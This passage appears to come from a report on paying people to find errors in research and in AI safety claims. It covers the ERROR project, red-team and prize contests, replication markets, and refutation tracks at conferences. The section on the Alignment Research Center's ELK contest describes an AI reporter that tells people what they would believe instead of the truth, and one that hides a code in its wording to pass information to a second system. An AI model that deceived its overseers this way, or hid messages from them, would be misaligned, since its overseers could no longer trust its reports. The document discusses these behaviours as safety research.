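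A promise from one company has limits. OpenAI tells hunters whose tests involve other companies' services to comply with those companies' terms. Some laws also apply regardless of the researcher's intent. For example, a person who gets a model to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 reporting systems they compared gave any guidance on this.

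FLARE-AI's designers first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to hadn't known that OpenAI and Anthropic had channels for reporting flaws. FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system and can send a single report to several developers, security bodies and public databases. It also lets people report anonymously, which only three of the 12 existing reporting systems allow.

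FLARE-AI lets people report flaws but does not pay for them. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. This definition covers a jailbreak but not a survey with too few respondents, even if the developer's whole safety claim depends on that survey.

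## What happened when scientists were paid to find errors in research?

In psychology, people can earn money for finding the kind of flaw in an argument that AI developers' bounties exclude. Since 2024, the ERROR project at the University of Bern in Switzerland has paid experts to look for mistakes in influential papers. According to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*, these mistakes include bugs in code, inaccurate citations, and statistical analyses that don't support a paper's conclusions. The last of these is the scientific version of an undercutting defeater.

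### How ERROR works

The psychologist Malte Elson founded ERROR with Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan. The university gave them 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) for four years, ending in January 2028, and they planned to publish about 100 reviews in that time. They choose highly cited papers themselves and don't let authors nominate their own work.

Reviewers receive a base fee of 250 to 1,000 francs whatever they find, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors. The maximum bonus is 2,500 francs. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that a reviewer earns the maximum when the review leads to a recommendation to retract the paper. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

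ERROR combines a fee with a bounty, but the bounty is fairly small. In the earlier worked example with five searchers, the bounty was about eight times the fee, because most searches found nothing. ERROR's organisers expect most papers to contain some errors, so a careful reviewer will usually have something to report.

ERROR's budget allows 2,500 francs for each of the 100 reviews, including payments to authors. A review with the highest base fee, the highest bonus and the basic payment to authors would cost 3,750 francs, so ERROR can't afford to find serious errors in most of the papers it checks.

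Authors have to agree to a review, partly because ERROR needs their data and code. They also commit to taking appropriate action if the review recommends it, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*. The reviewer writes a report, and the authors can reply. A third researcher, the recommender, then reads both and decides how severe the errors are. This role corresponds to the arbiter in a challenge to a safety claim. ERROR publishes the report, any reply and the decision. It can recommend that the authors seek a correction, but only the journal can issue one.

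### What the reviews found

The first review, in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how the brain holds back an action. Part of the paper surveyed earlier studies and concluded that about 40% of them had used unsuitable test settings. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, checked a tenth of the surveyed studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that he found a coding mistake in one figure, some studies Wessel had overlooked, and some wrongly copied values. None of these affected the results, and the journal's editor decided against a correction.

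Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study. They found more mistakes and made some new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error and never caught it. He also estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data after ERROR's review, according to Nature Careers. Even with an unusually cooperative author and a well-qualified reviewer, the review could show that the paper's main result had survived a close check, but not that the paper was free of errors. A sponsor couldn't expect much more from a review of a safety case.

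ERROR found its first major error in a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues. They studied whether police use lethal force disproportionately against Black people in regions where white residents show more implicit racial bias, and concluded that prejudice and stereotypes were linked to lethal force even after accounting for major demographic differences. According to the *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)*, this conclusion was partly wrong because the paper measured disproportion by subtracting one proportion from another, which didn't adjust properly for the size of the Black population.

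Suppose, for example, that Black people make up 10% of region A's population and 20% of the people its police kill, while in region B the figures are 40% and 60%. Subtracting the population share from the share of deaths gives gaps of 10 percentage points in region A and 20 in region B, so region B, with its larger Black population share, looks worse. But Black people's share of deaths is twice their share of the population in region A and only one and a half times in region B.

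With a better adjustment, the link between racial prejudice and police killings was no longer significant, but the link between the killings and stereotypes that associate Black people with weapons remained significant. The recommender graded this a major error and recommended a correction. The reviewer, Will Lowe, needed expertise to notice the flaw, which was in the step from the data to the conclusion. Once he had identified it, anyone with the data could run both models and compare them. Some objections to safety arguments could be checked in the same way if developers release the underlying results.

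Other reviews show why an arbiter has to look at the whole argument. In 2020, Lades and colleagues published a paper on people's daily emotions during the Covid pandemic. A study that runs many statistical tests will find some significant results by chance, and researchers can correct for this. The *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* found that the authors hadn't done so for the results in the article itself. With the correction, 11 of the 42 significant results were no longer significant. The paper's core conclusions still held, so the recommender graded the errors as moderate and asked the authors to seek a correction to the paper.

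In the *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, the reviewer objected that some analyses overstated how well a computer model could predict romantic attraction. The recommender thought this might have changed readers' conclusions if the paper had reported nothing else. But the authors had also tested their model on an independent sample, which gave more cautious results, so the recommender graded the errors as minor.

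A review can also be useful when it doesn't change a paper's conclusion. The *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* graded that paper's errors as minor, but the reviewer had to repair the code before reproducing the main results. The authors then promised to publish working code and cleaned data. Publishing these makes the next check much easier, but a reviewer judged on the severity of the errors found gets little credit for prompting it.

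### Few authors agreed, and the reviews came slowly

ERROR is far behind its plan to publish 100 reviews in four years, or about one every two weeks. By July 2025 it had finished four, Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. At the planned pace, it would have finished about 30 between the first review and that post. At least six reviews are now public, including one of a 2019 paper on genetically modified food. Some of the errors in that paper were probably typos.

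Only one of these six papers had a major error, but the sample is too small and too selective to show how common such errors are. By August 2024, ERROR had chosen 134 papers and had authors' agreement to review only 17. At that rate, it would have to choose nearly 800 papers to get 100 reviews. Many authors never replied, some no longer had their data, and others said they couldn't legally share it. Authors who suspect their work is weak can also decline. A scheme for AI safety claims would have the same problem if developers could decide which safety cases to open to challengers.

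The payment to authors probably does little to solve this, because even the full 500 francs is small compared with the embarrassment of a retraction. ERROR tries to reduce the embarrassment by treating minor errors as normal, and there are signs that this can work. After the Hehman decision, ERROR (2025) shared posts in which several researchers praised the authors' response and one called them role models.

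### Why is it hard to find reviewers?

ERROR also could not find enough reviewers and planned to add a journal, according to news reports in April 2026. A journal might help by giving reviewers a publication to put on their CVs.

Hussey told Nature Careers that reviewers may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which kinds of error are likely. They also can't have a conflict of interest with the authors, which rules out many people in a small field. Hussey has taught a master's course in finding errors since 2023, partly to train more potential reviewers.

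Wessel thinks $1,000 could persuade a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year to look for a bug in a prominent paper. That is about four and a half days' pay for the researcher, but less than a day's pay for a consultant who charges $1,500 a day. Poldrack agreed that strong enough financial incentives could work, although journals already struggle to find ordinary peer reviewers.

Reviewers with the right skills are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. They are the most likely to find the fee attractive, but they also have the most to lose, because criticising senior academics could harm their careers. The University of Bern's description of the project acknowledges that people who look for errors have "little to gain and much to lose". Raising the fee by a few hundred francs would not compensate a junior researcher for losing a future job.

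None of this shows which obstacle matters most. ERROR could test this by offering a higher fee in a random half of its invitations and anonymity in a separately chosen random half. If anonymity attracted many more people than money did, the main obstacle would be social. Social obstacles are probably at least as important for safety cases, because many qualified challengers might want to work for the developer they criticise.

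### The Red Team Challenge

Before ERROR, Arslan had tried paying people to find errors in his own work, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2018) published his announcement. His anonymous error-reporting form had received only one submission, so he set aside €2,500 for rewards. Rewards in Arslan's *Bug Bounty Program* range from €10 for a coding error that changes a number in the supplementary material to €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract. Arslan counts errors by type, so people can't earn more by listing every place where the same mistake appears.

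The prices also depend on how easily the two sides can settle a dispute. A coding error that changes a conclusion earns €200, but a better statistical method that changes a conclusion earns only €100. Arslan thinks a missing citation can be a serious fault, but he offers only a beer for one because he wants to avoid long arguments about money. This is sensible for a researcher who pays the bounties and judges the claims himself. In a scheme for safety arguments, where the disputed flaws often matter most, an independent arbiter would be a better remedy for haggling than lower bounties.

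Arslan took on that role in 2020, when Nicholas Coles, Daniël Lakens and colleagues ran the Red Team Challenge. Coles and his co-authors volunteered a psychology manuscript they were about to submit to a journal. Five critics with different kinds of expertise had three weeks to look for problems in it, with full access to the materials, data and code. Each received $200, and the organisers promised to donate to charity for each critical problem the critics found.

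The critics submitted 107 reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' replies and judged that they contained 18 distinct critical issues, about one for every six reports. He valued five major issues at $100 each, three smaller problems with reproducing the results at $20 each, and ten easily fixed problems at $10 each. The donation came to $660, so the organisers spent $1,660 in total, or about $330 for each major issue. That excludes the time Arslan and the authors spent on the reports, which was probably worth more than the payments.

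The major issues included two limitations of a key experimental procedure that the authors hadn't known about. They put off submitting the paper and planned another study. The criticism arrived while they could still act on it easily, whereas ERROR reviews papers that journals have already published. A developer would likewise find it easier to fix a safety case before announcing a release date.

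The bonuses' effect is hard to tell because the money went to charity, the critics were volunteers who had answered a public call, and no second group worked for the flat fee alone. The challenge does show that a small team can produce far more objections than an arbiter will accept, even when nobody on the team profits from each objection.

### Replication games

The Institute for Replication, founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, rewards people with authorship instead of money. At its replication games, small teams usually spend a day rerunning the analysis in a published economics or political science paper and testing whether reasonable changes alter the results. Participants can become co-authors of a larger paper that combines many of these checks. In one such paper, which covered 110 studies, the teams fully reproduced the results of more than 85% of the studies but found coding errors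 in about a quarter.

The institute has checked many more papers than ERROR, but this doesn't prove that authorship is a better reward than cash. Many economics journals publish authors' data and code, so the institute's teams don't need to wait for permission, and their checks can also be quicker. Sharing authorship among a large group may also protect each critic from some of the social consequences that deter ERROR's reviewers.

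The reports can also reach readers of the original paper. Brodeur's *Complete review of replication* (2025), a notice on the American Economic Association's website, links one paper to an independent report on whether its results could be reproduced. Readers of a safety case would benefit from a similar link to any outside review.

### Betting on which findings will hold up

Replication markets pay people for predicting whether a finding will hold up, rather than for explaining what is wrong with it. In a typical market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a new study confirms the original result and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders see about a 70% chance of confirmation. In early experiments, organisers gave each trader a small sum to trade with, and traders kept what they earned.

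Across four projects covering 103 findings, the prediction markets were right about whether a finding would replicate 73% of the time. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because about half of the findings replicated.

The largest test was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. According to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), 865 researchers assessed findings from a sample of 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Only about half of the attempted replications succeeded, and human experts were reasonably accurate at forecasting which ones would. Two teams collected these forecasts, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. One team, Replication Markets, asked people to forecast about 3,000 studies in ten rounds, each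 with a week of surveys and two weeks of trading. One participant finished first in six of the rounds, which suggests that a few people may be much better than the rest at forecasting replications, as with bug hunters.

SCORE also showed how often competent researchers disagree. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of their reanalyses gave nearly the same numerical result as the original paper, though 74% reached the same conclusion. So an arbiter can't assume that a developer made a mistake just because a challenger reanalysed its test results and reached a different conclusion. The challenger has to explain why the new analysis is better.

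Markets are hard to apply to safety claims because someone has to settle the bets, and waiting to see whether a model causes a catastrophe is a bad way to do that. A sponsor could instead have forecasters bet on whether an independent team would get the same result on a particular safety test, then rerun a random sample of the tests. A low price wouldn't count as a defeater because it doesn't identify a specific flaw for the developer to answer, but it could help the sponsor decide where to send paid reviewers.

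### What does expert checking cost?

The prices below cover different kinds of work, so they give only a rough idea of what a sponsor might have to pay. The Unjournal pays researchers to evaluate papers outside the usual journal system, and its figure is a target from a comment on Gelman's blog.

| Scheme | What people check | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| ERROR | A published paper with its data and code | 250 to 1,000 francs, plus up to 2,500 francs for errors |
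| Red Team Challenge | A finished manuscript with its data and code | $200, plus $10 to $100 to charity for each accepted issue |
| Arslan's bounty | Arslan's own research | Mostly €10 to €400 for each error, with no base fee |
| The Unjournal | A research paper | About $450 on average |

In October 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a commentator on a mathematics social network, wrote that a big AI company was willing to spend $5 million on paying mathematicians to read AI-generated papers. The commentator estimated about $7,000 a paper, or perhaps seven days' work at expert consultants' rates. If this one person's estimates are right, the money would cover roughly 700 papers. The price per paper is about six times ERROR's highest base fee, but only about a third of the earlier estimate for each reviewer of DeepMind's safety case.

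AI is making some kinds of error checking much cheaper. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested how well AI models find errors in research that evaluates public policies. They report that in July 2026 one model found 99% of the errors in test papers that each contained a single error, while the best models eighteen months earlier found about 30%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

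These figures don't show how many false alarms a model raises, which also affects the arbiter's workload. Even so, there is now little reason to pay a person €50 for a coding error that a model can find almost for free. A sponsor could run an automated check first, give the results to the developer and every challenger, and save its bounties for flaws the check missed.

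## Can a prize get a safety argument refuted?

In 2022 and 2023, several charities and research organisations offered prizes to people who could improve or overturn their reasoning. Some asked for attacks on arguments about AI risk, which are about as hard to settle by testing as a developer's claim that a particular system is safe, though none of the contests was about a claim of that kind. The sponsors mostly judged the entries themselves, and most promised to reward the best ones even if nobody refuted anything.

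OpenAI's more recent prizes have rewarded exploits. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a $500,000 contest to find new vulnerabilities in two of the company's models. OpenAI's biology bounty pays for jailbreaks.

### GiveWell and the effective altruists

GiveWell recommends charities by estimating how much good each one does per dollar. In September 2022 it asked the public for critiques of these estimates that could materially change its conclusions. GiveWell received 49 qualifying entries and chose the winners itself. It paid two first prizes of $20,000, eight prizes of $5,000, and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants.

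One researcher split the entries into 100 suggestions and tracked what GiveWell planned to do about each. GiveWell expected one winning entry to change its estimate for a water charity by roughly 5 to 10%. It didn't expect the contest to change which charities it recommended.

The other winner, Noah Haber, won first prize for arguing that GiveWell's method favoured charities whose estimates were too high by chance. His main recommendation was to simulate the uncertainty in each estimate. A year later, GiveWell replied in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it was already mostly solving the problem by adjusting its figures sceptically. It promised more routine checks but rejected Haber's main recommendation, deciding not to invest more in modelling.

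An earlier critique seems to have mattered more. In July 2022, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell overestimated the long-term benefits of treating children for parasitic worms. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30%, and thought the change would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for inspiring the contest, bringing its total spending on critics to about $120,000. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) argues that an organisation giving away tens of millions of dollars should pay well for even a fraction of a percent more efficiency. On $30 million of grants, a 0.4% improvement would cover the $120,000, though not the staff time.

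*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of any idea or organisation in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The panel initially had 13 judges, most of whom worked for organisations in the movement or sat on their boards. The judges asked how far each entry had changed their minds about something important. They received 341 entries and split $120,000 among 31 of them, but did not award a further $100,000 they had considered offering for work likely to change the movement's course.

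Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes, worth $20,000, for a review of Cotra's influential forecast of when AI would transform the world. Lin argued that the forecast hadn't established that existing kinds of algorithm could scale up far enough. This argument is an undercutting defeater, and the judges paid for it even though it left open when such AI would arrive.

The two panels valued the same work very differently. The effective altruism panel gave Alex Bates $25,000 for a review of GiveWell's model and a companion piece, and gave the critique about worms $1,000. GiveWell gave Bates $5,000 for the review and gave the worms critique $20,000. The comparison isn't exact, because GiveWell awarded the $20,000 partly as thanks for the idea of a contest. But a challenger deciding whether to enter either contest could hardly have predicted the reward.

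The effective altruism contest also had an awkward source of money, a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One entry argued that the movement was ignoring conflicts of interest that came from relying on rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. It didn't win a prize, although one judge listed it as worth highlighting. FTX went bankrupt the month after the organisers announced the results, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The entry hadn't predicted this, and there is no evidence that the source of the money swayed the panel. Even so, judges spending a donor's money have a reason to be wary of rewarding an attack on that donor.

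In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the contest treated effective altruism's core assumptions as given and signalled that critics should soften their criticism. The judges awarded the essay $1,000, though many of them disagreed with it.

### Answering entries with counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI safe, ran a contest in which entrants proposed solutions to a problem and the organisers, rather than the entrants, tried to refute them.

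The problem was how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows, which the center calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief puts a screen showing the diamond still in place in front of the camera, then steals the diamond. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to say so. But the reporter may instead learn to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe.

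The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set the standard for winning in advance. To win at least $5,000, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had already published, so that the center needed a new one to defeat it. Especially promising or original proposals could earn up to $50,000. If the center published another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that too.

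One group of entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a reporter that only repeats what a viewer would believe gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is there. The center replied that a reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the video. The center had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

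Others suggested rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some task. In the simplest counterexample, the reporter hid a code in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by restricting the wording and checking answers for consistency. To refute these proposals, the center had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in statements about facts nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded full prizes.

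The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its ELK prize and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions (*ELK prize results*). Nobody solved the problem. Several entries contained ideas that were new to the center, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The result is less disappointing given that a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to work on it.

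A developer could use the same standard for objections to its safety case. It would publish the objections it knows about, along with its answers, and a challenger would win by raising an objection that those answers don't cover. The developer wouldn't have to admit that it had changed its mind.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as new. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center calls one case ambiguous because the counterexample had the same structure as an old one but wasn't technically the same. The center also acknowledges that it made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes. It was strict about one conflict of interest, as Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on the center's board.

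### Paying for a change in probability

The largest prize of this kind was never paid. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, September 2022) gives the probabilities that the Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund, used to guide its grants. The fund put the chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic and permanent results, at 15% if such AI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It made a similar offer for its 20% estimate that such AI would arrive by 2043.

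Bayes' rule shows how strong an argument had to be. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. Lowering it to 3% takes a ratio of about 5.7. Raising it from 15% to 35% takes evidence about 3 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and raising it to 75% takes a ratio of 17.

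Stating probabilities has advantages. Entrants know exactly what they are attacking, can earn the same money by arguing for a higher or a lower number, and earn nothing for quibbles. Beckstead and colleagues wanted large changes to the probabilities because these would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for their grants.

However, the probabilities were Beckstead's own, and nobody else could check whether an essay had moved them. The fund would also have had to pay at least $500,000 for each large move. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before the planned deadline, and a judge might have struggled to separate its effect on the probabilities from that of the essays.

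A commenter on *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* thought the $1.5 million prize had always been unlikely to pay out and the smaller prizes were a more realistic incentive. The fund had promised to award at least six of the smaller prizes regardless of whether its probability estimates changed. These would total at least $195,000 if nobody won a larger prize.

When FTX went bankrupt in November, entrants were left with unfinished work and no prize. Arel (2022) reported in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* that they had spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more. This is another reason to set the prize money aside before a contest opens.

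Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller replacement. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked for essays on the same two questions and offered six prizes totalling $225,000. The contest replaced payment by threshold with a score based two-thirds on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and one-third on how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The judges were anonymous employees whose estimates of the risk ranged from about 5% to 50%, so the panel had no single estimate for an essay to change.

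The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the winning entries hadn't moved the judges "a ton".

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, although nobody had entered them in the contest. GiveWell also found an especially useful critique outside its own contest. Sponsors should therefore be willing to reward criticism that already exists. Vaintrob and colleagues did this by accepting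 recent work and offering a 5% commission to anyone who referred a winning piece that its author hadn't entered.

Several readers were surprised when Open Philanthropy gave a first prize to an essay arguing that interest rates would be higher if investors expected transformative AI soon. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal and regretted not entering it. He also complained that nobody could tell which of the winners' points had persuaded the judges and which they had rejected. Naming a winner without reasons would be worse in a contest about a safety case, because regulators and customers would have to guess whether the safety claim still stood. The judges should rank the entries and say separately whether any defeated the claim.

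### Should the sponsor be the judge?

The philosopher David Thorstad asked Open Philanthropy to add outside judges because its staff had strong and unusual views about AI. Schukraft shared the worry about groupthink and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. But Schukraft replied that the contest was meant to update Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Beckstead and colleagues gave a similar reply for the Future Fund, saying that they would learn most by focusing on their own probabilities.

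Thorstad answered that the arguments Open Philanthropy finds compelling may differ from the arguments that are compelling. Another commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy could commit to acting on the judgement of a more diverse group.

Schukraft's reply is reasonable for a foundation that wants advice on its own grants. It works less well for an AI developer, because other people bear much of the risk if the developer is wrong. They need to know whether the safety argument is sound, and they learn little about that from the fact that the developer wasn't persuaded.

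As a compromise, the Future Fund planned to have a company called Good Judgment choose a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to review some of the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied someone one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that person at least $200,000. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would admit it was a mistake. They described superforecasters as a smart and impartial lay jury, but acknowledged that their record was proven only on shorter-term questions.

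FTX collapsed, so nobody knows how well this would have worked. For a safety claim, the jury's probabilities would be a better basis for payment than the developer's. Each juror could privately state a probability that the claim is true after reading the safety case, and again after reading the challenge and the developer's reply. The sponsor would pay if the median fell by an amount fixed in advance. The developer then couldn't avoid payment by refusing to be convinced, but the jurors would need enough technical help to follow the argument.

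### Most entrants work for nothing

The table shows how thinly each sponsor spread its money. It leaves out the separate awards to the Happier Lives Institute and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Contest | Entries | Entries paid | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Effective altruism criticism | 341 | 31 | $120,000 | $352 |
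| GiveWell | 49 | 49 | $99,500 | $2,031 |
| Open Philanthropy | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

At the consultant's rate of $1,500 a day, Open Philanthropy's average would pay for just over one day's work and the effective altruism contest's for about two hours. Each reviewer of DeepMind's safety case needed about thirteen days. People who already wanted to write an essay will do it for that much, but few are likely to check a long safety case closely for flaws.

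*AI safety prizes* points out that people with good ideas may be too poor or too cautious to work for the chance of a prize, and suggests combining prizes with money up front. Vaintrob and colleagues offered to help entrants look for advance funding. If they provided the advance, they would deduct it from any prize the entrant later won. GiveWell's $500 payments worked like a small base fee for anyone who met a minimum standard.

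Unlike a bounty, a prize can also reward someone who checks an argument carefully and reports that it holds up. The rules of the effective altruism contest allowed such an entry to win.

### Small standing offers

For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has sent a cheque for $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. Many recipients have framed the cheque instead of cashing it. The offer works partly because Knuth can usually check a reported error himself and has little to lose by admitting it.

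*Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) listed 21 beliefs about AI held by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. It offered at least $20 for the best evidence for each belief and $20 for the best evidence against it. With bonuses, the total came to between $1,040 and $1,840, and Palisade judged which evidence was best. One reader wrote around fifteen arguments. But the organisers said they were more interested in obvious evidence than in conceptual problems with the beliefs, so the offer was closer to paying for a search of existing research than to a prize for refutation.

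A writer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, offered $1,000 on his profile page to anyone who changed his view, and reported that nobody had tried to claim it. Another user replied that he hadn't known about the offer and rarely looked at profiles. The writer admitted that he had posted little since adding the offer.

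## Do critics gain or lose by publishing refutations of AI claims?

A critic who wins no prize or bounty can still build a reputation by publishing a refutation. Machine learning researchers earn their reputations mainly by publishing papers at three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and having those papers cited. A refutation therefore helps a critic's career only if a respected outlet accepts it and other researchers notice it.

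Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that conferences make refutations too hard to publish. In June 2025 they proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track, a separate stream for papers that show what is wrong with earlier ones. They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to critiques. Several of them have published refutations, so they would benefit from such a track.

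### The case for a refutations track

Some critics don't think a refutation is worth writing up as a paper. One researcher found that the inventors of a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned rival, but described the error only on Twitter and said publicly that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. Another example is Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into numbers. The original paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from across the internet.

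Reviewers are another obstacle. Those uninterested in the original paper see little point in a critique of it, and a few have ties to its authors. One critic chose a journal that invites reproducibility studies and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers.

The proposed track would accept failed reproductions and also criticisms of the conclusions drawn from correct results. For example, several well-known papers predicted that AI models would deteriorate rapidly if developers trained them on the output of earlier models. The papers' results were correct, but critics, including some of the people behind the proposal, objected that the experiments unrealistically discarded all older data at each step. When the critics trained models on a mix of real and generated data, the models deteriorated little or not at all.

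Under the proposal, a critique would have to be rigorous, constructive and about something central to the original paper. Reviewers would reject quibbles and disputes over who deserves credit. They would also consider how influential the original was and how far the critique changed the field's understanding, so a sound refutation of an obscure paper would score badly. That would be a weakness in a scheme for safety claims, because a safety case can depend on a test that few people have heard of.

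The criticised authors would be able to respond and would probably take part in the review, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't say whether those authors would get a vote on the outcome. They shouldn't get one, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of objections to its own safety case. Critics also might not be able to stay anonymous to reviewers, because they often cite their public exchanges with the authors as evidence.

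Schaeffer and colleagues answer three objections to a special conference track for critiques. One is that the main tracks already accept important critiques. In 2021, for instance, an award went to a paper that questioned years of claimed progress in reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. They reply that it covered more than 16 prominent papers, some six years old, and that the field had already wasted a lot of time by then. Another is that a special track would attract petty or hostile papers. They hope the review criteria and the authors' replies would prevent this.

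The last objection is that refutations can be wrong too. Critics of one method for protecting AI models from deceptive inputs first claimed that it didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest strict review with several rounds of discussion. This would help, but it would delay the critique, and a developer may release a model before the discussion ends.

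### What did the conferences adopt for 2026?

No major conference appears to have adopted the proposal for 2026. NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' paper in its 2025 position paper track. It then took a narrower step, announcing in *MLRC 2026* that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) would become an official conference track.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began in 2018 as an exercise in which people picked a published paper and tried to reproduce its results. Its organisers gradually raised the rewards, because researchers get little credit for work that isn't new. They moved from a specialist journal to the more prestigious *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), arranged poster sessions at NeurIPS, and held their own conference in 2025. The error-hunting project ERROR planned a journal for a similar reason.

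MLRC (2026) lists 16 papers accepted for presentation in Sydney on December 10. That is few for a conference that received more than 27,000 submissions the year before. It isn't clear whether few people submitted papers or the organisers rejected many, and it is too early to tell whether the papers will help anyone's career.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires authors to get their work into TMLR first, and the papers don't appear in the conference proceedings. They will probably count for less than ordinary NeurIPS papers when their authors apply for jobs. The papers must also focus mainly on reproducibility. The critique about training on generated data might qualify, because the track welcomes tests of whether a claim holds in new settings, but a paper that only objected to an inference probably wouldn't.

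RecSys, a conference on recommender systems, has narrowed its reproducibility track. Its *First Call for Reproducibility Papers* excludes "reflective works" and papers on methodology, both of which the track accepted the year before.

| Outlet | What it accepts | What a critic earns |
|---|---|---|
| Main conference tracks | Any research that reviewers find new and important | A full conference paper |
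| TMLR | Research papers, including reproducibility studies | A journal paper |
| MLRC at NeurIPS 2026 | Reproducibility studies that TMLR has accepted | A journal paper and a presentation at NeurIPS |
| ICLR's blog posts track | Posts that discuss published research | A reviewed post on the conference's site |
| ICLR's public comments | Comments on papers under review | Little formal credit |
| Proposed refutations track | Critiques of influential papers, including their reasoning | A conference paper linked to its target |

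AI has made reproducing results much cheaper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 conference papers. Automated judges found at least one false or contested claim in 23% of them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offered participants free computing time and prizes totaling $4,000 in computing credits, or less than 60 cents for each of the 6,816 reports. Small rewards can therefore produce a lot of checking, but separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and someone still has to work out which results were right.

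Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used AI to compare 87 papers with their code and found 609 discrepancies (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these and judged only 10% to be wrong or trivial. If software can find such discrepancies reliably, critics will gain little standing by reporting them, though they may still gain it by explaining which ones undermine a paper's conclusion.

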